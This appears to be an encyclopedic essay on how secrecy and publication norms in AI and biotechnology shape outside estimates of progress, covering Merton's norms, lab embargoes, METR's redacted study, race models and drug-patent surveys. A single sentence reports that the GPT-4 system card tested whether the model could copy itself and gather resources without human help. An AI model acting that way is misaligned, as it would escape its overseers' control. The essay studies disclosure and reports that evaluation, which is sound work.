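# Secrecy and publication norms in AI and biotechnology research, and their effect on outside estimates of progress

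## What does it mean to withhold a research result?

Withholding a research result means keeping all or part of it from people outside the group that obtained it, temporarily or permanently. Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what to disclose, when, and to whom. Both affect outside estimates of how fast a field is moving, because outsiders can count only the results they can see. In artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, companies do much of the leading work, while universities and military organisations work on overlapping problems under different disclosure rules.

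Most disputes about secrecy in these fields concern capability results, or findings about what a system, method or organism can do. Examples include the findings that an AI model can detect flaws in commercial software and that a strain of influenza can pass between mammals.

### Why science expects publication

The best-known account of why scientists are supposed to publish comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms: judging claims by impersonal criteria, sharing findings, disinterestedness, and organised scepticism. Merton called the second norm "communism" because it treats findings as the common property of the scientific community. Secrecy is the direct opposite of this norm. He inferred the norms from what scientists wrote about their profession and from their indignation at colleagues who violated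 them. His essay therefore describes the standards scientists hold one another to, which may differ from how they behave. Later critics proposed that scientists also live by "counternorms".

The norm influences individual scientists most strongly through credit. Merton argued that a scientist who discovers a law of nature does not own it and can claim only recognition, which depends on publication. This is why scientists have long quarreled over who was first, as the camps of Newton and Leibniz did over the differential calculus. It is also why Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished, has a mixed reputation. Merton quoted Aldous Huxley's remark that such a man seems "selfish and anti-social", and took it as a sign that people condemn suppressing a discovery even when the discoverer gains nothing by it.

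Publication also shows a result to people with the skill to find faults in it. Merton believed that fraud was very rare in science (he gave no figures) and attributed this to scrutiny by fellow experts, not to any unusual honesty among scientists. He added that scientists have more incentive to evade the norms when they deal mainly with lay people, who cannot check their claims. An investor or patient reading a company's press release is in much the same position.

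Publishing a finding also lets other researchers use it. Newton's line about standing on the shoulders of giants, which Merton traced back to at least the twelfth century, means that each generation starts from what the last one made available. Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other organisations together to work on AI policy, similarly argues that openness in AI research lets others reproduce experiments, correct errors and, when findings are dangerous, start work on defences.

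The reward for being first encourages secrecy until publication. According to *Open laboratory notebooks*, an essay on sharing laboratory records as the work proceeds, scientists widely believe that they should keep findings secret until a peer-reviewed journal has printed them, a habit that goes back to Galileo's time. Partnership on AI has suggested that researchers who want to delay a risky paper without losing the credit could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the paper appears, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the same text existed on the earlier date. This protects only the researchers' claim to have been first, and nobody else can check the finding or build on it until the paper comes out.

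Merton thought common ownership of findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He cited an 1897 case involving the American Bell Telephone Company, in which an American court affirmed that an inventor may keep an invention from the public entirely. Some scientists, including Einstein, patented their own work, which Merton read as a defensive measure to keep it available for public use. Scientists employed by a company are expected both to share their findings and to treat them as private property, and their employer usually decides which expectation prevails.

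### What researchers keep back, and how

A result has several parts, and its owner can disclose some of them while keeping the others.

The most complete form of withholding is to conceal that a result exists. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three unreleased models that had finished training since July and another unreleased model from 2022. In biotechnology, the public learned of the first gene-edited babies, in China in 2018, only after they were born. Partnership on AI notes that for some findings, even announcing a new capability could be dangerous. Such a finding is an information hazard, meaning true information that would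 cause harm if it spread.

More often, researchers disclose that a result exists but withhold the method. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its conclusion that progress had accelerated, but redacted much of what explained the acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI companies also usually disclose little about their training data. The companies have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and improving security, but withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

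Researchers may also publish a paper but withhold the thing it describes. In AI this is generally the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. In biology it may be a strain, a cell line or a compound. Without it, readers can follow the paper's argument but cannot test it. *Hidden*, a review of gaps in research reporting, gives the example of dietary supplements. Studies in rodents and humans report benefits from proprietary blends whose full composition the makers do not disclose, so other laboratories cannot repeat the work properly or tell which ingredient had which effect.

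Of all the things a paper can leave out, failed attempts are the ones whose absence readers are least likely to notice, because nothing in a published success points to them. A method that worked once in two tries can produce the same paper as one that worked once in two hundred. *Are We Sure We Fully Understand What an Infodemic Is?* points out that journals' reluctance to print negative or null results can strongly bias the literature. Publishing the results that look good and leaving out the rest is called selective reporting. Selection can also favour bad results. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI states that it picked its examples of the model's behaviour to illustrate safety problems, so they show what GPT-4 could do wrong but not how often it did so.

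Organizations differ in how they withhold results as well as in what they withhold. Some results are never published. *Voice is the New Blood*, an analysis of start-ups that infer illness from recordings of speech, calls this strategy "stealth research", a term from a 2015 article about the blood-testing company Theranos and other medical innovators. According to *Voice is the New Blood*, start-ups have little incentive to publish because it takes time and money and has no measurable effect on what they are worth.

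Delaying publication is a milder form of withholding. Partnership on AI distinguishes waiting until safeguards are ready, releasing weaker versions before stronger ones, fixing a date in advance, and waiting for some outside event, such as a rival group coming close to the same result. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Delay can also be unplanned. On January 16, 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* asked the virologist Thijs Kuiken to review a paper with strong evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. The rules of peer review required him to keep the paper confidential, but he found a way to get the data to the World Health Organization. *Are We Sure We Fully Understand What an Infodemic Is?* treats such an omission as a form of disinformation. That seems too strong for a confidentiality rule that serves authors well in ordinary times, but the case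 shows that even a few days of delay can matter in an epidemic.

Researchers may also release a result only to selected people. OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to early versions of GPT-4 to look for dangerous behaviour. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how avian flu spreads among mammals, which would have limited the full text to a smaller group. Access that depends on vetting is usually called managed access.

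Finally, an organisation can announce a result but withhold the evidence. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced its first human implant in brief social media posts. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 essay by an editor-in-chief, objects that the company had neither registered the study in the public database of clinical trials nor published a peer-reviewed paper. Unlike the other forms of withholding, this kind of announcement adds a claim to the public record without giving outsiders any way to assess it.

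The table sets out the scheme. Every real case has an entry in both halves, one for what is withheld and one for how it is withheld.

| | AI example | Biotechnology example |
|---|---|---|
| **What is missing** | | |
| Existence of the result | Anthropic's three unreleased models of 2026 | First gene-edited babies |
| Method | Causes of Anthropic's research speedup | Theranos's blood test |
| Data | Training data of general-purpose models | Speech recordings held by health start-ups |
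| The thing itself | Full version of GPT-2 | Proprietary supplement blends |
| Failed attempts | GPT-4 outputs left out of its system card | Null results that journals decline |
| **How it is missing** | | |
| For good | Anthropic's unreleased 2022 model | Stealth research by start-ups |
| By delay | GPT-4 before its launch | *The Lancet*'s coronavirus paper |
| Release to selected people | GPT-4 for outside testers | Avian flu paper (redaction considered) |
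| Announcement without the evidence | METR's redacted findings on Anthropic | Neuralink's first human implant |

### Where outsiders look for evidence

Researchers in most sciences traditionally publish their results in peer-reviewed journals. Before a paper appears, the editor sends it to independent experts, who look for errors and may ask for changes. Reviewers miss flaws and have biases, so their approval raises confidence in a result but doesn't settle it. A preprint is a paper that researchers post publicly before peer review, which shortens the delay but leaves the checking to readers. The distinction between journals and preprints has become less clear. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes journals that review manuscripts only after making them public.

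The law lets inventors choose between disclosure and secrecy. A patent gives the inventor exclusive rights for a limited period in exchange for publishing a description of how the invention works. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it secret, though not against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. The choice affects what scientists can say and when, notably in drug companies, where an early paper can spoil a later patent claim. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that trade secrets in AI can include models and the ways companies develop and evaluate them, so a company may regard even its test results as confidential.

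Test results in AI are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so scores can be compared between models and over time. Bengio and colleagues caution that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for, and that high scores do not reliably predict performance in real use. Even an outsider who saw every score would therefore have an imperfect picture of a model's abilities.

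AI companies often publish scores in a system card, a document that reports their tests of a model's abilities and risks. The GPT-4 card covers the model's tendency to invent facts, its use in cyberattacks, and a preliminary test of whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help, but it excludes the model's handling of images. Because the company writes the card and decides its scope, a system card is evidence from an interested party, though it is often the most detailed evidence available.

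An internal model is an AI model that the company that built it uses but has not released, though researchers' definitions vary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the category by the work a model does, such as writing training code or generating training data, and so includes models that customers can also use. The narrower sense, limited to unreleased models, is better suited to questions about hidden progress. A company may still publish information about an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it.

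The disclosure lag is the time between when researchers obtain a result and when outsiders can learn of it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported its release on March 14, 2023, about seven months later. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) puts the period of internal availability before release at six months. These figures measure slightly different things, so any statement about lag needs to specify when the lag starts. It also needs to specify which part of the result is meant, because a company can reveal a model's abilities on one day and its training method years later or not at all.

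### Two opposite errors

Secrecy can lead outsiders to miss progress. This is the worry about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that observers and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the pace of progress because most research happens within the labs. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the interviewees know the incentives involved.

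METR's study estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved, on an index of benchmark scores, at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), argues that the internal models in METR's data rule out one reading, in which Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still defend that reading. Adding the most recent of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That revision is small next to the remaining uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the internal models did more to show that progress had accelerated than to establish by how much.

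The opposite error is to believe in progress that does not exist. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded Theranos in 2003, claimed that the company could run more than 200 diagnostic tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Theranos reached the market in 2013 through the pharmacy chain Walgreens while disclosing almost nothing about how its technology worked. According to *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact*, running so many tests on so little blood was still unrealistic in 2018. Secrecy hid the absence of a result, and outsiders who took it as a sign that the company was protecting something valuable were wrong.

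A company with a real advance and a company with none can look alike from outside, because both may decline to show their methods and cite competition as the reason. The error in an outside estimate depends on how much is missing and on how the missing results differ from the visible ones, and outsiders can't normally observe either. Independent reviewers with access to the private evidence help, within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who accept the findings are therefore relying on METR's judgement about material that almost nobody else has seen, but if they discount the findings for that reason, they may miss a real acceleration.

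## Why do AI companies keep results from competitors?

AI companies keep results from competitors mainly because a good method earns more while nobody else has it. Publishing also has benefits, and for most of the 2010s the largest companies thought these outweighed the advantage of secrecy, so they published freely. They became more secretive as the market for AI products grew. By several accounts, they now also hold back some findings because they would be embarrassing.

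### What publishing gains and costs

Publishing helps a company hire, which gives it a selfish reason to be open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputation with peers and future employers. This preference is probably strongest among the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do.

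Bostrom adds that a company may own something that becomes more valuable when other people use its idea, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells support for it. Outsiders also improve published methods, and the company can use their improvements. Published successes impress investors and sometimes rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that economists have explained disclosure in patent races as a way to signal strength, make cautious competitors give up, or create prior art, a public record that stops anyone else from patenting the idea.

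An AI company that publishes a result gives up some of its lead, because rivals who read the paper can skip the failed attempts. Copying still takes time and effort, so the company stays ahead for a while even after publishing. It therefore loses only the extra time that secrecy would have kept it ahead.

In an example with invented numbers, a company finds a cheaper way to train its models and earns an extra $10 million for every month in which no rival has the method. If it publishes, rivals need 6 months to copy the method. If it keeps the method secret, they work it out for themselves in 12. Publishing therefore shortens the company's lead by 6 months and costs it $60 million. If publishing also brings recruits, reputation and outside improvements worth $80 million, the company should publish. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

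| Invented case | Value of lead per month | Lead if published | Lead if secret | Cost of publishing | Gain from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | 6 months | 12 months | $60m | $80m | Publish |
| Larger market | $30m | 6 months | 12 months | $180m | $80m | Withhold |
| Faster copying | $10m | 2 months | 12 months | $100m | $80m | Withhold |
| Larger market, but secrets leak | $30m | 6 months | 8 months | $60m | $80m | Publish |

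Secrecy seems to give AI companies some lead over competitors, even though researchers change employers often and take what they know with them. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that people at top labs commonly say talent moves so fast that the research might as well be published. If that were entirely true, companies would gain almost nothing from secrecy and would have little reason to accept its drawbacks, but they do accept them.

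The example's weakest assumption is that the gain stays at $80 million. A good recruit is also worth more in a larger market. The number of recruits a company loses through secrecy depends on whether its rivals publish, since a researcher who wants to publish can only leave for an employer that allows it. Each company that stops publishing therefore reduces the number of recruits the others would lose by stopping.

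### From open publication to embargoes

In the decade before ChatGPT, technology companies recruited academics by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*. The best-known product of that arrangement is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design OpenAI used to build its GPT models. In the same year, Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, though they did not always release the code. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was still publishing heavily in 2022. Sifted, a European start-up news site, cites an estimate that DeepMind was responsible for 12% of that year's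 most-cited AI papers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In terms of the example above, the release showed that the market was larger than Google had assumed and that a rival could build a popular product on Google's own published idea. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relies on Washington Post reporting, describes how Google changed its policy in early 2023 so that researchers could release a paper only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into its products. Google acted partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Under such a rule, the disclosure lag depends on how long it takes to ship a product.

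OpenAI went further in March 2023, when it published GPT-4's test results but withheld the model's architecture, its training data and the amount of computing power used to train it. Its technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly in the past, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away. Since safety and commercial interest were both reasons to withhold the details, the decision doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

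Albergotti reported that by February 2024 the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford University's AI institute, said that large companies still published many papers but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind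 is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind did not dispute the embargo in its reply, but said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

Industry's share of published AI papers has also fallen, but the decline began before ChatGPT, so secrecy after 2022 can't explain it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, after which its share fell by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of experimental papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. Industry's share can also fall simply because universities publish more. Companies may also need conferences less, since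 the 2025 paper suggests that they can now win citations and attention without them.

The industry papers that still appear have become better documented, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the average paper improved because companies stopped submitting the research they had most reason to protect.

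### What changed in 2026

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Albergotti in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He also said the decline of open research was one of the limits on how fast AI can advance. If he is right, secrecy slows progress as well as hiding some of it, and outsiders who adjust only for hidden results will overestimate progress. Hassabis did not say how large the effect was.

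DeepMind has since lost many researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, analysed public information on 20,900 people at ten AI companies and shared the results with Nolan in August 2026. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. It made 49% of researcher and engineer hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Of the people who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

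Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the losses coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, the prospect of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, and low morale. The Financial Times also reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the researchers who wrote its AlphaFold2 paper on protein structure to other projects, some of them connected with Gemini, Google's main AI model.

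Hiring at other companies is evidence against publication rules as the main cause. Anthropic and OpenAI also guard the methods behind their best models, yet in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left and OpenAI hired 5.7, so researchers evidently do join secretive companies. Secrecy may have hurt DeepMind more because of what its staff expected when they joined. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory.

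In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over outside evaluators' reports. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to a rival. One proposal would bar an evaluator placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the whole text. Conflict over what to publish is hard to avoid, even with goodwill on both sides, because a fact that helps an evaluator judge a model's risks may also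 help a competitor build one.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, Yeni Şafak's summary of a November 2026 Axios story. The employees cite safety, but withholding a model also keeps it from competitors, so safety and competitive motives are as hard to separate here as they were with GPT-4.

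Some Chinese developers have made the opposite choice and published their methods along with their models' weights. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave the architecture, the computing time used and the amount of training data, though not the data itself. OpenAI had withheld similar details for GPT-4. One possible reason for DeepSeek's openness is that a company trying to catch up has less of a lead to protect, and free weights can win it users and a reputation abroad.

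Conference papers are weaker evidence of Chinese openness. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 544 papers from Alibaba and 203 from Tencent, against 98 from Meta and 57 from Google. But Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American firm, has the most of any company laboratory, at 612, so the ranking may reflect closeness to Chinese universities as much as company policy. A paper written with a university also may not describe a company's best model.

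### Unflattering results and unpublished safety research

A company may also withhold a finding because it makes the company look bad, even if the finding would be of no use to a competitor. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report in which researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A wish to look good explains only the work on Google's models. DeepMind may have held back the work on OpenAI's models to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI, or to avoid helping it fix the flaws.

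This evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because Sherwood News, The Next Web and Nolan all draw on the same newspaper report. That report relied on interviews with current and former staff, many of whom may have had grievances. Their accounts make it likely that DeepMind blocked some papers to protect its image, but don't show how many, or whether the papers were good enough to publish.

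Outsiders cannot easily work out what share of technology companies' studies go unreported, because they have no list of the studies that the companies began. In medicine, researchers register trials in advance, so a reader can look for trials whose results were never reported. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that journals publishing technology research do not usually require registration, even for experiments on how a company's products affect people's health.

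Staff accounts indicate that AI companies keep some of their safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, collects several. In a July 2025 essay on his time at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company does publish most of its research on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. The two statements are compatible, because French-Owen mainly meant practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, a former employee, said that he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that OpenAI made it much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

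Two senior researchers at Anthropic gave a milder account. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several ways a company could profit from keeping safety research to itself. A technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and a company that alone knew how to meet a future safety law would gain customers when the law took effect. A company might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why its own models lacked it. In a similar case, employees of self-driving car companies told researchers in 2025 that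 their companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

However, most unpublished research may have an ordinary explanation. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that no journal would publish, and some findings would help people misuse the models. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. The accounts support little more than that, since they come from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and cover different years.

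Outsiders will underestimate how advanced AI safety is if companies hide techniques that work, and overestimate it if companies hide problems they cannot solve, as the former policy researcher's remark suggests they do.

### Does revealing progress calm a race or speed it up?

A company decides whether to disclose its results according to its own interests. Several researchers have used mathematical models of a race to try to answer a separate question, which is whether everyone else is safer when competitors know each other's progress.

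*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

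In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

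When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, which is an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e). If that figure is above 1, both teams choose complete safety.

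**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** A strong team can infer that it is probably ahead, so it has room to take precautions, while a weak team has to take more risk. The equilibrium is s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up must set its own safety more than Δ lower to overtake, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can stop cutting corners at s = Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking.

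Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, and e is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one wins with a safety level of 0.95, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If both teams know both capabilities, the gap of 0.1 reduces the leader's safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5 instead, public knowledge would make the race completely safe, because the weaker team would see no point in trying to catch up.

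The overall risk is the average risk across all the capabilities that chance might assign. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

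Ignorance is safest in both rows, but knowing rivals' positions increases the danger only in the upper row. The paper claims in its abstract that danger rises as teams know more about each other, but its formulas support only a narrower claim. In its discussion, it more cautiously recommends sharing information where enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

Much of this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. Their model concerns two states developing a dangerous military technology and adds a number, m, for decisiveness. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

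e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, a 73% chance when m is 10 and a 99% chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In this model, public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to skimp on safety if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on m, which is lower when luck matters more. With high enmity (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. When luck plays a large part, skimping on safety gains a state little even against a close rival, so closely matched states that know each other's position raise their safety faster as m falls than states that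 know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close competitor, and the Americans hurried to launch their own four months later. That same year, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted of mass-producing missiles. American planners believed they were behind and built far more missiles than they otherwise might have. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile case also fits poorly, because competitors in the model cannot bluff. In real races, competitors respond to what they believe about one another. OpenAI, for example, began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, because of a rumour.

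It isn't obvious where today's AI companies fall. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes most new language models. A high m would make it dangerous for closely matched laboratories to know how close they are. But companies can share a market, and coming second in it is much less bad than losing an arms race. This lowers enmity, which makes the race safer whatever the competitors know.

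Both models treat capability as fixed and cover only what happens when others learn of it. But publishing a method also makes its readers more capable. Bostrom argues that openness about code and algorithms would therefore bring competitors closer together, leaving computing power and data as the main differences between them. A leader with a small margin could not pause for safety work or accept a safety measure that made its AI much slower. If making an AI safe took six months of extra work after the rest of the system was finished, a less careful rival would overtake any company that did the work.

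He concludes that openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals is probably good, but that openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capability is more dangerous. He also sees a benefit in close competition, because it makes it less likely that one small group will control the technology. He partly relies on a prediction that safety work would be fairly open anyway, so general openness would mostly speed up other AI research. The accounts from OpenAI staff cast some doubt on that prediction.

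Companies could also reveal whether they have stopped advancing their AI. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose advances all add to a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop too. If firms cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will stop first. Secrecy is harmful in this model even though the firms want the same outcome. To end the race, they would need to be able to check that their rivals had stopped, which in principle they could do without learning how anyone's AI works.

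## Why do biotechnology and drug companies withhold results, and what does it do to the public record?

Biotechnology and drug companies have the same reasons as AI companies to keep results from competitors, but they rely more on patents, which let a company publish an invention and still stop others from selling it. They also withhold results that would be of little use to competitors, such as trials in which a drug did no better than a placebo. Because companies must report many of those trials to a regulator, researchers have been able to compare the trials reported to the regulator with those that were published.

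### What companies patent and what they keep secret

A company that finds a promising molecule can apply for a patent on it. The application has to describe the invention well enough for another specialist to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish it 18 months after filing, even if the company's scientists never write a paper. The patent usually expires 20 years after filing, and testing the drug in patients takes up many of those years. Filing early therefore leaves less time to sell the drug under patent protection, but a company that waits may find that a rival has filed first.

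Whether a company patents an invention or keeps it secret depends partly on what rivals could find out anyway. They can buy a drug and analyse it, so secrecy does little to protect a molecule already on sale. A method of growing cells or purifying a protein is used inside the factory, where rivals can't see it, and if one of them copied it from a patent, the owner might never know. Companies therefore have good reason to patent molecules and keep manufacturing methods secret.

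*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey answered by 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers. Managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected. The table compares all industries with drug laboratories, of which 49 answered about products and 48 about processes. The columns add up to more than 100% because firms often protect one innovation in several ways.

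| Method of protection | Products, all industries | Products, drugs | Processes, all industries | Processes, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 54% | 51% | 68% |
| Patents | 35% | 50% | 23% | 36% |
| Being first to market | 53% | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| Manufacturing skill and facilities | 46% | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 33% | 31% | 25% |

Drug companies valued patents more than most manufacturers did, yet they rated secrecy about as highly as patents for protecting products and nearly twice as highly for protecting processes. They applied for patents on 96% of their new products but only 42% of their new processes.

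Secrecy scores well even for products, partly because companies can use it before filing for a patent, and partly because they can patent some features of a product and hide others. The scores also count every innovation equally, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, a method might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations and still protect nine-tenths of their value. This is especially likely in the drug industry, where a few successful products can earn most of the profit.

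The survey also asked about the last invention each laboratory had decided not to patent. Of those who answered, 47% said that the application would disclose too much, and 24% gave this as their main reason. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Even more respondents, 65%, said that rivals could legally invent around the patent. The two problems compound each other, because a competitor can learn from the published description and then change the design just enough to avoid infringing.

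Secrecy seems to have become more important in the decade before the survey. In a similar survey from 1983, secrecy did not rank first or second for product innovations in any of 33 comparable industries, but in 1994 it did in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* is now old, but *Innovation and Appropriability*, which uses a nationally representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015, also finds that firms on average consider patents less important than trade secrets.

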